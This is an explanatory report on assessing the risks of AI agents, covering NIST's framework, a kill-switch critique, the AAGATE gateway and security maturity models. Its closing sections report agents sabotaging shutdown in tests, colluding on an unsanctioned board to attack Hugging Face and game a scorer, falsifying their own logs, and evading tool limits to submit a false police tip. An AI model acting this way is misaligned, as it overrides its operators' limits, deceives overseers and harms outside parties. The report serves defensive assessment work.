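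Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical commentary, describes the profile's guidance on two subcategories. Under Map 3.3, the profile recognises that an agent's scope can grow or shrink with its objective. Under Map 3.5, it recommends checkpoints for human oversight. These can be triggered by a count, such as minutes of unsupervised work or API calls made, or by an event, such as a request outside the agent's defined scope.

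The profile's autonomy scale runs from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions. The booking agent was closest to L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, so the developer could treat these three controls as a minimum.

Other parts, such as removing weapons data from a model's training material, have little to do with a booking assistant. The profile also acknowledges that managing agents' risks takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI, and that techniques for measuring deception and emergent behaviour are immature. An organisation that maps those risks may have to record many of them under Measure 1.1 as risks it cannot measure.

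### Whether its controls assume away the problem

The Stanford commentary calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents' risks and agrees with its advice to treat agents as untrusted. But it argues that the profile's controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address", because they would work on agents that act in separate steps, stop when told and stay within a fixed scope, while the profile describes agents that don't behave this way.

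The commentary first objects to checkpoints triggered by a count of API calls. An agent may search, fetch data and hand work to another agent in one run, so the agent has already made the important decisions by the time the count triggers a review. This is a sound objection to numerical thresholds, because the booking agent can leak a record with one database query and one email, long before a checkpoint set for every 50 calls.

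But agents do work in steps where a checkpoint could fit, and Stanford Law School's commentary goes too far in saying they don't. Each tool call is a separate request, and the software around the model can hold it until somebody approves. The commentary's own remedy, human approval before any sensitive action, depends on such checkpoints. According to PPC Land, the profile also includes advance approval for messages to outsiders and checks of an agent's plan before it acts.

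The objection to kill switches is stronger. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged their own shutdown 79 times out of 100, and it calls for safeguards against this, but the commentary says it doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would keep working if an agent tried to get around it. Stopping one agent also doesn't stop other agents it has already given tasks or keys to. The booking agent works alone, but a script it had started in the background might keep running after the developer closed OpenClaw. The developer should therefore also be able to cancel the agent's database login and keys from another device. This works whatever the agent is doing, as long as it can't issue itself new credentials.

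The commentary argues that fixed permissions don't suit agents whose scope changes as they work. It proposes a filter that allows only listed actions, and a dry run that compares the agent's intended actions with what its owner has approved. Somebody still has to write the list in advance, so these controls largely assume, as fixed permissions do, that the agent's scope can be set beforehand. Their advantage is that the software checks every action just before it happens.

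The commentary prefers controls from its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, but it reports no test in which they worked better than the profile's. The profile's users can still take one improvement from the commentary without adopting the catalogue, by recording for each risky action on the map whether the control works before or after the action.

### AAGATE, an attempt to build Map into software

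Checking every action before it happens requires a point that every action passes through. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform built around such a point. The platform is for organisations that run many agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across a group of servers. It carries out all four NIST functions partly in software. Map uses MAESTRO's layers, Measure uses AIVSS scores, and Manage uses continuous attack testing.

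The central component for Map is the Tool-Gateway, which handles every action that affects something outside the platform:

1. An agent that wants to send data, query a database or change a file places a request in a queue.
2. The gateway compares the request with a list of permitted actions and a limit on their number.
3. If the request passes, the gateway carries it out.
4. The gateway records the request and the response in a log, with a cryptographic code that would reveal any later change.

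Network rules block every other outbound route. The other component, the Agent Name Service, is a register where each new agent records its identity, its capabilities and a key that proves its identity. Together, the two components give the organisation a current record of which agents exist, what they can do and what they have done, whereas an ordinary risk map shows only how things stood when it was made.

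An agent that an employee runs on a laptop would never appear in the register, so organizations still need to search for shadow agents. The software also covers mainly Map 4 and parts of Map 2. A log of actions can't show what an agent is for, whether it is worth its cost or how badly a leaked address could hurt somebody. Huang and colleagues in effect accept this, because in their table of duties for Map, staff document each system's context and enter the risks from suppliers.

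Their table of duties for Govern oddly makes the "governing" agent that operates the platform's kill switch responsible for setting the switch's thresholds, with an executive accountable for the result. That is close to the situation in the title of the Stanford commentary. An organisation that copies the design should have a person set the thresholds and deny the agent permission to change them.

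Huang and colleagues have released an open-source prototype and show screenshots of it, but they report no evaluation. They give no figures for how many attacks the gateway stops, how many legitimate actions it blocks or how fast the "millisecond kill-switch" works. They call their combination of tools a "strong, defensible hypothesis", and it has yet to be tested.

The scoring also needs an update. One of the paper's examples is a supply chain anomaly with a base score of 9.3 and a factor total of 1.0. It gets 5.0 under the old AIVSS formula, so the platform tracks it, patches it and notifies the owner. Under version 0.8 with default multipliers, the same inputs give 9.4, which is Critical.

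The booking developer can use the main idea without Kubernetes, because OpenClaw's own gateway could hold the list of permitted recipients. Shell commands would bypass that list, so the developer would still need the sandbox with no network access, which serves the same purpose as AAGATE's network rules.

### Where NIST's own work stands

NIST is revising the AI RMF, and its website describes version 1.0 as "being updated". The numbering of the Map categories may change, so an assessment that cites them should name the version. The framework's title does not yet reflect the change in federal terminology. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last changed on 30 September 2026 and still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework", along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

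Several other projects deal with agents more directly. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that the community develops and maintains, and research on agents' security and identity. By October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so a search under the old name alone will miss newer work such as that month's incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which the centre helped write.

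NIST's control overlays may be its most useful project for an assessor. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, adapted to one kind of system. *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of NIST slides from a meeting on 5 May, describes how NIST writes one. NIST chooses a use case, assesses the risks, selects and adapts controls, and looks for risks that no existing control covers. A proposed volume on agents, NISTIR 8605D, will draw on more than 500 responses to NIST's request for information about agent security. In May, NIST was still drafting the general method and the volume on predictive AI, and it planned the series for 2026 and early 2027.

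Even a finished overlay won't replace an organisation's own map. NIST bases the controls on a "notional" risk assessment of an imagined deployment, so each organisation has to compare that deployment with its own. NIST also assumes that the organisation has a security programme, a stated risk tolerance and some knowledge of SP 800-53. A bank would have all of these, but the booking developer probably has none.

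The Cyber AI Profile applies another NIST guide, the Cybersecurity Framework, to AI. People who commented on the preliminary draft asked for more about agents, and in May NIST presented three ways to add it: a separate section, additions throughout the profile, or changes to only the most relevant parts. In sample text for the second option, NIST repeats its advice to give each agent its own identity and adds that passwords and keys should go in an approved vault rather than in code, prompts or configuration files. The booking business keeps its database login in a configuration file, so the developer could move the login to an approved vault now. An initial public draft, another workshop and the final version were still to come.

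Related work on identity and attacks is further along. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on how agents identify themselves and obtain access, and NIST has released its draft attack taxonomy.

### Three frameworks from outside the United States

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, and auditors can certify compliance with it. The EU AI Act is a law whose heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is voluntary and the only one of the three specific to agents. The table shows where each one fits into the sequence.

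| Step | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and description | The organisation defines which AI systems its management covers and documents their resources | The provider of a high-risk system writes technical documentation | The organisation considers what the agent will do and which tools and data it needs |
| Tiering | The organisation sets its own risk criteria | The law sets the classes, mainly by what the system is for | The organisation decides which uses are suitable for an agent |
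| Threat mapping | Risk assessment (clause 6.1.2) | Risk management system (Article 9) | Assessment of the risks before deployment |
| Impact analysis | Separate assessment of effects on people and society (clause 6.1.4) | Fundamental rights impact assessment for certain users (Article 27) | Part of the same assessment |
| Scoring and testing | Estimates of likelihood and consequences | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance | Tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards |
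| Decision | Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk | The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable | The organisation limits the agent's powers and chooses the actions a person must approve |

The biggest difference is in tiering. Under the other frameworks, the organisation decides how much scrutiny an agent gets, but it can't choose the agent's class under the EU AI Act. The Act's classes depend on specific uses. It lists assessing a person's creditworthiness, for example, but not making a payment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* oversimplifies this by stating that agents count as high-risk if they manage critical enterprise infrastructure, process biometric data, execute financial transactions or control machinery. The booking agent would probably not be high-risk, but the same software could be if a company used it to screen job applicants. ARC would put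 both agents in Tier 3 because of what they can reach.

An organisation that has finished the NIST version can reuse most of it for the other frameworks, but it should check any published crosswalk (a table that matches the parts of one framework to those of another). The crosswalk by Huang and colleagues matches Map to the EU AI Act's article on data governance and puts Article 9 under Govern, although Article 9 requires the provider to identify and analyse risks, which is part of Map. It also cites clauses 8.5, 8.6 and 8.7 of ISO/IEC 42001, which don't exist because clause 8 ends at 8.4.

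Singapore's framework comes closest to the way this assessment has treated the booking agent, because it first limits what an agent can do and only then relies on people to monitor it. *Agentic AI Governance Frameworks 2026* (giovannicoletta, 2026) lists erroneous actions, bias, security breaches and disruption of systems among the main risks in such frameworks. Because this list includes the agent's own mistakes, an assessor who uses it is less likely to overlook the faulty database command.

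## Judging how mature the assessment process is

Maturity levels measure how consistently an organisation carries out assessments, while NIST's Map function and the other frameworks describe what an assessment should cover. An organisation could follow one of these frameworks carefully for a single agent and then not assess the next one because the person who understood prompt injection had left.

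The idea comes from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge its software contractors before hiring them. The CMM has five levels:

1. Initial: success depends on the efforts of particular people.
2. Repeatable: a team can repeat what worked on an earlier project.
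3. Defined: the whole organisation follows a standard process.
4. Managed: the organisation measures how well the process works.
5. Optimizing: it uses those measurements to keep improving.

Later models keep this progression but often change the number of levels and their names.

### Threat assessment in SAMM

OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which dates from 2008, grades how securely an organisation develops software. It has five business areas with three practices each (Fucci, Alégroth and colleagues, *Evaluating software security maturity using OWASP SAMM*, 2024). Each practice has two streams, or lines of work, and each stream has three levels with one question each, for a total of 90 questions.

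Threat Assessment is one of these practices. OWASP describes the practice's first level as best-effort identification of high-level threats, the second as standardised analysis across the organisation, and the third as proactive improvement. The application risk profile stream covers much the same work as sorting agents into risk tiers, and the threat modelling stream covers producing a risk map. The right-hand column below lists what an assessor looks for before accepting a "yes".

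| Stream and level | What the organisation does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk profile, level 1 | Classifies applications with five to ten simple questions, such as whether they handle financial data | An inventory; an agreed classification that covers the critical business risks and that the application's team understands |
| Risk profile, level 2 | Scores all applications, including old ones, for security, privacy and effects on other applications | Profiles in a central inventory that follow the organisation's risk standard; checks on their quality |
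| Risk profile, level 3 | Reviews the profiles periodically | Significant changes trigger a review; past results improve the method |
| Threat modelling, level 1 | Studies high-risk applications as the need arises | Use of a simple checklist such as STRIDE; saved results |
| Threat modelling, level 2 | Uses one standard method, matched to each application's risk | Staff training; a method that covers diagrams, threats, fixes and validation; reviews after changes; records in the teams' usual tools |
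| Threat modelling, level 3 | Keeps improving the method and automates parts of it | Lessons from earlier threat models; regular reviews of existing ones, for example every year; threat modelling tools |

Level 1 requires little work. OWASP says a team can start with a whiteboard or a piece of paper, and advises against long workshops and long lists of minor threats. The booking developer would meet the level 1 criteria for threat modelling by going through the data flow diagram with STRIDE and saving the risk map.

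At level 2, OWASP expects quantified profiles, because a simple high, medium or low rating is no longer enough for an organisation that has to compare many applications. The profiles help only if their numbers are meaningful, and numbers produced by multiplying ranks, as in CBRA, may not be.

The level 2 requirement to consider effects on other applications suits agents well. OWASP gives the example of an application that changes data another application treats as read-only. A profile of the booking agent alone would likewise miss how a faulty command affects payments and reports.

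### Scoring a company with 40 agents

Suppose a travel company buys the booking business and now has 40 agents on its list. The example below replaces SAMM's "application" with "agent", and the company's answers are invented.

At levels 1 and 2, the answer depends on how many applications the organisation covers: none scores 0, some 0.25, at least half 0.5, and most or all 1. At level 3, it depends on how regularly the organisation reviews its work.

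| Stream and level | What the company does now | Score | What would raise it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk profile, level 1 | It has sorted 34 of the 40 agents into tiers with the same questions | 1 | Nothing more |
| Risk profile, level 2 | It has full profiles in a central inventory for 10 agents | 0.25 | Profiles for most or all of the others |
| Risk profile, level 3 | It never reviews a tier | 0 | Continuous review, prompted by changes such as a new tool |
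| Threat modelling, level 1 | It has risk maps for 12 of its 20 top-tier agents | 0.5 | Maps for the other eight |
| Threat modelling, level 2 | One team, which runs six agents, has training and a standard method | 0.25 | The same training and method for the other teams |
| Threat modelling, level 3 | It never reviews its method | 0 | A review at least once a year |

An assessor adds up the scores in each stream and averages the two streams:

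Risk profile = 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25

Threat modelling = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75

Threat Assessment = (1.25 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 1.0

The company scores 1.0 out of 3 even though it hasn't finished level 1. Eight of its most dangerous agents have no risk map, but its partial work at level 2 makes up the missing points. OWASP chose to give this partial credit in *SAMM Core V1.5* (2017). Before then, a practice's base score stayed at the highest level the organisation had completed, which led to awkward discussions about whether a partly true answer should be "yes" or "no".

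The score also depends on how many agents the company knows about. If a proper search found another 40, the company would have sorted only 34 of 80 into tiers. Its answer to the first question would drop from "most or all" to "some", and its overall score would fall from 1.0 to about 0.63, even though it would understand its risks better. Anyone who reports a maturity score should therefore state how many agents it covers and how the organisation searched for them.

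OWASP's *SAMM Scoring* warns against "score chasing", which means maximising a score instead of aiming for a level that fits the organisation's risks. The travel company would gain 0.25 by mapping the eight remaining top-tier agents, but 0.375 by completing its central inventory. A manager who wanted the higher score would finish the inventory first, although the unmapped agents are probably more urgent.

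OWASP's remedy is to set a target for each activity and measure the distance to it:

Percent to target = 1 − (sum of the gaps ÷ sum of the targets)

If the company aims for 1 on every question at levels 1 and 2 and 0.5 at level 3, its targets add up to 5. The gaps add up to 3, so the company is 40% of the way to its targets. Suppose six months later it has mapped all the top-tier agents and has profiles for 20 agents. The gaps then add up to 2.25, and the figure rises to 55%.

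OWASP also measures progress since the first assessment:

Progress to date = (current score − first score) ÷ (target score − first score)

The company's practice score has risen from 1.0 to 1.375 and its target is 2.5, so its progress to date is 0.375 ÷ 1.5, or 25%. Progress to date uses the ordinary SAMM score, which counts work beyond a target, so extra work on an easy activity can hide a lack of progress on a harder one. Percent to target leaves out that extra work, which makes it the safer figure to show a board, as long as nobody sets the targets low to make it look good.

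### How AIMA adapts SAMM to AI

OWASP used SAMM as the foundation for its AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), which came out in August 2025 according to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026). AIMA also has three levels, but it covers much more than security. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* lists its eight domains:

- responsible AI principles, such as fairness and transparency;
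- governance;
- data management;
- privacy;
- design;
- implementation;
- verification;
- operations.

Threat assessment is part of design, alongside security architecture and security requirements. AIMA uses the same two streams for every practice, whereas SAMM's streams vary by practice. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA*, "Create & Promote" means embedding a practice in the organisation, and "Measure & Improve" means monitoring and refining it. For threat assessment, a company might show progress in the first by training every team to map threats, and in the second by checking whether its maps predicted later incidents.

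An organisation can choose a light or a detailed assessment. In the light version, assessors go through yes-or-no questions, usually with the help of interviews and documents, and don't verify the answers extensively. In the detailed version, they also look for proof that the work happens and is good enough, for example by reading project documents to see whether staff regularly assess the risks of AI models, and they collect figures on how well each practice performs.

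AIMA's scoring rule is stricter than SAMM's current one. An organisation reaches a level only if it can answer "yes" to every question up to that level, and it gets a "+" if it also meets some of the criteria for the next level. This rule resembles the one that OWASP dropped from SAMM in version 1.5, although SecurityCareers.help describes it as the SAMM scoring model.

Under AIMA's rule, one debatable answer among the travel company's six SAMM answers decides its result. The company has risk maps for 12 of its 20 top-tier agents, and the assessor has to call that either "yes" or "no". A "yes" puts the company at Level 1+, while a "no" leaves it below Level 1. The strict rule does have the advantage that advanced work can't make up for a missing basic step.

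AIMA's eight domains cover AI systems in general, so an assessor would consider an agent's threats under design, its tests under verification and its incidents under operations. The domains don't single out the questions that matter most for agents, such as what an agent may do without approval and whose credentials it uses. An organisation that adopts AIMA should add those questions itself.

It should also expect a lot of work that has little to do with threats. Tripwire, a security company's site, points out that no single team can be responsible for an assessment that covers ethics, data, governance and engineering, and that tools for testing bias or defending models against attack are often limited. SAMM's six Threat Assessment questions would give a more precise answer to a company that only wants to grade how it assesses its agents.

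### Two models with five levels

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) grades a company's whole programme for securing its use of AI. It has 12 categories. Its five levels come from the CMM, and the top two are called "Capable" and "Efficient". Assessing an agent before deployment falls under the category for risk and provider assessment. Other categories cover agents' identities, logs of their actions, limits on their tools, and the response to a compromised agent.

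Each category has one to three control objectives per level, starting at Level 2 because Level 1 means the organisation has no AI-specific capabilities. The Alliance chose objectives that distinguish one level from the next, so they are signs of maturity and not a full list of controls. For example, one sign of Level 2 is that staff reconcile three sources by hand, such as the company's agent register, bills and login records. That process is repeatable, but the Alliance wouldn't recommend it as the final state.

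A companion document explains why each objective indicates its level and what an assessor should inspect, such as logs, settings, register entries or training records. The Alliance lets an organisation replace an objective with one of its own that represents the same level of maturity. This makes the model easier to adapt to each organisation, but two organisations at Level 3 may have met different requirements as a result.

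*How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, is a much quicker exercise, with 15 questions that take about ten minutes. The questions are grouped into three "pillars". Protect covers the security of AI systems, Utilize covers the security team's own use of AI, and Govern covers policy and oversight. An organisation scores itself from 0 to 5 on each question. The table shows the descriptions for four questions directly relevant to assessing agents.

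| Subject | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Approved tools only, with known gaps | Comprehensive, with owners, data classes and approved uses | Coverage and changes measured | Continuous automatic discovery |
| Agents' identities | Some agents have their own credentials | Every agent has its own identity, limited access and a human owner | Credentials change and expire automatically | Access granted only when the context requires it |
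| Attack testing | Ordinary security tests include AI systems but don't examine them deeply | Basic simulated attacks, with defences matched to MITRE ATLAS | A dedicated testing team and automated tests | Continuous testing that detects new techniques |
| Risk management | Informal awareness of AI risks | Risks on a register, with a defined method | A quantitative method and a formal risk appetite | Predictive analysis of emerging risks |

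These descriptions are more useful for agents than AIMA's domains because a reader can see at once what to do next. If the travel company lists only approved agents, it is at Stage 2 for inventory. It could reach Stage 3 by finding the others and recording an owner, a data class and an approved use for each.

One of the 15 questions mentions threat modelling as part of secure development, but the descriptions of that question's stages don't. A company with secure pipelines and live detection of prompt injection could match the Stage 4 description without having drawn up a risk map.

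SANS tells organisations to give themselves no more than 2 for anything they can describe but can't support with a document, policy or metric. This is a sensible rule for a process that has to continue when staff change. If the booking developer attacks a copy of the agent every week but writes nothing down, nobody else can repeat the tests or learn from them. But the people filling in the questionnaire have to apply the rule to themselves. A document can also exist without anyone following it, so a policy that requires a risk map for every agent is weaker evidence than the maps themselves.

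Two further rules limit the overall score. It can't be more than one stage above the Govern score, and it can't be more than one stage above the lowest of the three pillar scores. Govern is one of the pillars, so the second rule makes the first redundant, apart from any effect of rounding.

The limits prevent a good average from hiding a serious gap, but they can also give a low score to a company that assesses its agents well. A company at Stage 4 for both Protect and Govern can't score above Stage 2 overall if its security team makes almost no use of AI, which puts it at Stage 1 for Utilize. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves the security team's use of AI out of what it grades. A company that uses the SANS questionnaire for its agents should report the relevant answers separately.

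Levels from different models aren't comparable, even when the numbers match. SAMM includes quantified risk profiles at level 2 of 3, while SANS doesn't expect a quantitative method until Stage 4 of 5. None of the organisations behind these models suggests that everyone should reach the top level. OWASP's *Quick start guide for version 2.0* doesn't require level 3 in every category of SAMM. The Cloud Security Alliance considers Level 3 to 4 reasonable for many large companies and Level 2 to 3 for smaller ones, because the cost of Level 5 often outweighs the reduction in risk.

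### Whether higher scores mean fewer incidents

The case for maturity models is plausible. A company that lists all its agents, trains its staff and reviews its maps after changes should overlook fewer threats than one that relies on luck. But maturity scores alone can't show whether it also has fewer incidents.

OWASP's *Benchmark Report* analyses 30 SAMM assessments, mostly of large multinational companies. The average score was 1.44 out of 3, and OWASP thinks a random sample of companies would score lower. Design, the area that includes threat assessment, averaged 1.5, and verification was lowest at 1.12. OWASP concludes that organisations often invest in security practices without systematically checking whether they work. The report has no figures on incidents, so it can't show that companies with higher scores are safer.

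A study testing this would have to account for company size, because large companies tend to have more formal processes but also attract more attackers and run more systems. Mature organisations also keep better logs, so they may report more incidents because they notice more. A fair comparison would follow similar companies over several years and count incidents that were discovered in the same way, for instance through customers' complaints. For agents, it would also have to allow for how much each one could do, because a company whose agents only read calendars will have few serious incidents at any level of maturity.

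Self-assessment makes the scores less certain. People who grade their own work may interpret the criteria loosely or assume that a written rule is followed in practice. For these reasons, OWASP's experienced assessors expected self-assessments to produce higher scores than independent assessments, but in the benchmark their scores were lower.

That result is weak evidence that organisations rate themselves modestly. Independent experts carried out more than 80% of the 30 assessments, which leaves at most five self-assessments for comparison. OWASP also suggests that teams treat an outside assessment as an audit and prepare for it, and that many assess themselves first and fix the gaps before inviting the expert. For those teams, the expert's score would reflect fixes made after the self-assessment.

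An outside assessor isn't a complete safeguard either. OWASP notes that a team with a low score can raise it quickly by designing a training programme or updating its policies, without improving much. The travel company could raise its score the same way by giving all 40 agents a risk map copied from one template.

The answer also depends on whom the assessor asks. In a study by Fucci and colleagues, 17 employees of a company that makes a financial services platform answered the SAMM questionnaire separately, and seven employees then took part in a group discussion. People in different roles rated the company's maturity differently and struggled with questions outside their expertise. The combined survey answers differed from the group's conclusions only for certain practices, so Fucci and colleagues consider the quicker survey a workable method.

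This supports using several respondents, but it doesn't establish that the scores were right. The study covered one company, three people took part in both the survey and the discussion, and both methods relied on what employees believed about their own organisation. The gaps in knowledge may be wider with agents. The person who built an agent may not know whether anyone has accepted the risk, and a compliance officer who knows the policy may not know that the agent can run shell commands.

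OWASP's *SAMM Assessment Guide* recommends asking what has happened, such as when somebody last updated a policy, because asking whether staff update it can invite a hopeful answer. It also suggests requesting evidence early in an interview, since people answer more carefully once they realise the assessor may check. An assessor of the travel company could pick five agents at random and ask to see each one's risk map, latest test results and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. The sample should include agents that appear in bills or login records but not on the official list.

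OWASP's *Step 2* reserves the detailed, evidence-based assessment for organisations that need absolute certainty about their scores. A team planning its own improvements needs only a rough score to see what to do next. A company that wants to show its score to customers or a regulator should use the detailed assessment.

### Why a mature process can still run a dangerous agent

The travel company could eventually score 3.0 on Threat Assessment while its booking agent still runs on default settings, with a risk score of 9 on MATRA's scale for the leak of customers' records.

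This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. The company might have mapped the threat, tested it and given the results to an executive, who accepted the risk because a stricter agent would annoy customers. In that case, the decision was bad even though the process worked. Or the booking agent might be one of the few that nobody has assessed, because covering "most" agents earns the same full point as covering all of them.

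Averaging scores across practices can hide a gap in one of them. OWASP gives the example of three practices that score 0, 3 and 3, for an average of 2. If security testing were the practice that scored 0, a company could have excellent risk maps but would not know whether its controls worked.

Standardisation can also spread a mistake. If the company's template covers only attackers, all 40 risk maps will leave out the faulty database command, and the company will gain points for using the same method everywhere. Staff working in their own ways would be less consistent, but one of them might have asked what happens when the agent gets a routine request wrong. SAMM's third level is meant to correct such gaps by feeding lessons back into the method, but the company may discover this gap only after an accident.

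The Cloud Security Alliance says its model doesn't establish whether a particular AI project is secure, and offers its AI Controls Matrix for that purpose. OWASP has tried to connect the two questions in a model for agents, published in June 2026 in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) explains that an organisation places each agent on two scales, one for the type of deployment and one for how well the organisation governs its agents.

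The types of deployment include AI tools that staff adopt without approval, assistants built into a supplier's product, agents that staff assemble without writing code, agents that run code, and agents the organisation builds itself. At Level 0 on the governance scale, the organisation doesn't recognise that agents bring risks of their own. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy. Level 2 requires formal policies, named owners and human approval of high-impact decisions, and Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, kill switches and rules that software enforces.

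A coloured grid then shows whether the governance suits the deployment. Green means it does, yellow means the people responsible may not see everything the agent does, and red means the agent is running without the governance it needs. "Don't operate in the red cells," said Ariel Fogel, who co-led the work.

Before the sale, the booking business ran a code-executing agent with no policy on agents and no defined limits on autonomy. The grid is meant to expose this kind of mismatch between a powerful type of agent and governance at Level 0 or 1. According to OWASP, an organisation in this position can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. A large travel company could afford continuous monitoring, but a solo developer would do better to remove the agent's access to other customers' records, which lowers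 the risk immediately and doesn't require a mature process.

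## How assessments go wrong and when to repeat them

An organisation can complete every step of an assessment and still produce a wrong risk map. The table lists five common failures, each with a sign that a reviewer can check for without redoing the assessment.

| Failure | Sign that reveals it | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| The record is out of date | The agent's current model, tools or permissions differ from the recorded ones | Inventory |
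| The diagram lacks a route | A log or test shows data moving between parts that the diagram doesn't connect | Data flow diagram |
| The map treats the agent only as a victim | Every threat source on the map is an outsider | Threat mapping |
| Assessors disagree | Two people who score the agent separately get different results | The answer on which they differ |
| Agents work as a team, but the assessor studied each one alone | Agents exchange messages or share files, and no row covers the group | Threat mapping and testing |

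### Out-of-date records and missing routes

If the booking developer installs a calendar plugin a month after the assessment, the risk map is out of date, even though every row was correct when it was written. The developer can detect the change by comparing the inventory record with OpenClaw's current settings.

A missing route is harder to find because the record may match what everyone believes about the system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. An assessor who drew the diagram from the test instructions would have left out the internet connection. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test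 environment would probably have revealed it.

Anthropic's search for such incidents was also incomplete at first. It covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, and found three incidents. In August, staff assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The first search depended on a judgement about which tests could have reached the internet, so an assessor should record what a search left out as well as what it found.

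### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

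The data flow diagram was the first chance to catch this. The agents shared an internal service that did not keep its users' activity separate. Their link through that service would have appeared in a diagram of every connection their permissions allowed, but not in one limited to the intended connections.

Threat mapping could also have revealed the danger. An assessor who asked what an agent might do if it couldn't finish its task could have added a row for cheating and traced it to the outside systems the agent could reach. METR concluded that the group reached milestones its members likely couldn't have reached alone, so tests of single agents would probably have underestimated the danger.

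OpenAI says agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, which would have been a good reason to reassess the isolation before July. METR did not examine that period, so its report doesn't establish who knew about the boards at the time.

The case also casts doubt on agents' logs, which assessments often rely on as a control. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR studied, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but larger ones might have been harder to detect. An agent's log is better evidence if the agent can't change it or the software that writes it.

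The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so any link between the break-in and particular steps of an assessment is inferred from what the agents did during the break-in.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

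- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent an invented tip through the witness form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

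The control column of the risk map should have exposed this gap. A list of forbidden actions doesn't cover the ones its author forgot, and it works only if the agent obeys it. Software that blocked all form submissions on live websites would have stopped the tip however the agent interpreted its instructions.

The same concern could have come up during impact analysis. An assessor who considered people outside the company might have asked whether a random web page could contain something like a police tip line or a hospital's appointment form. In this case the harm was small because the tip was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police.

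Detection was also slow. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The agent as a source of harm

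No outside attacker directed the agents in either case, and the affected websites and systems belonged to other people. A risk map that listed only malicious customers, competitors and thieves as threat sources would have omitted both cases.

NIST, NSA and CISA address this with the idea of a control incident, which covers an agent's uninstructed actions. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, like the break-in, which was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or contacts an outsider without permission.

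The definition covers the actions of "one or more" agents, which matters when agents direct each other. At OpenAI, one coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. An investigator who looked at each agent separately might conclude that many were following instructions, but neither the operator nor an outside attacker had given those instructions to the group.

This gives the assessor a threat source that is hard to classify as either an attacker or an accident. Anthropic says most of the behaviours in its October report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. OpenAI likewise calls the main model in the Hugging Face case "highly-persistent". Such an agent may have an attacker's skill without any hostile aim, so the assessor should estimate likelihood from what could block its task, what else it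 can reach and how capable it is.

A control that works well against ordinary mistakes can fail against a persistent agent. A read-only database role stops the faulty booking command, but the agent might then look for the old login in the configuration file and try again. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing security controls on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

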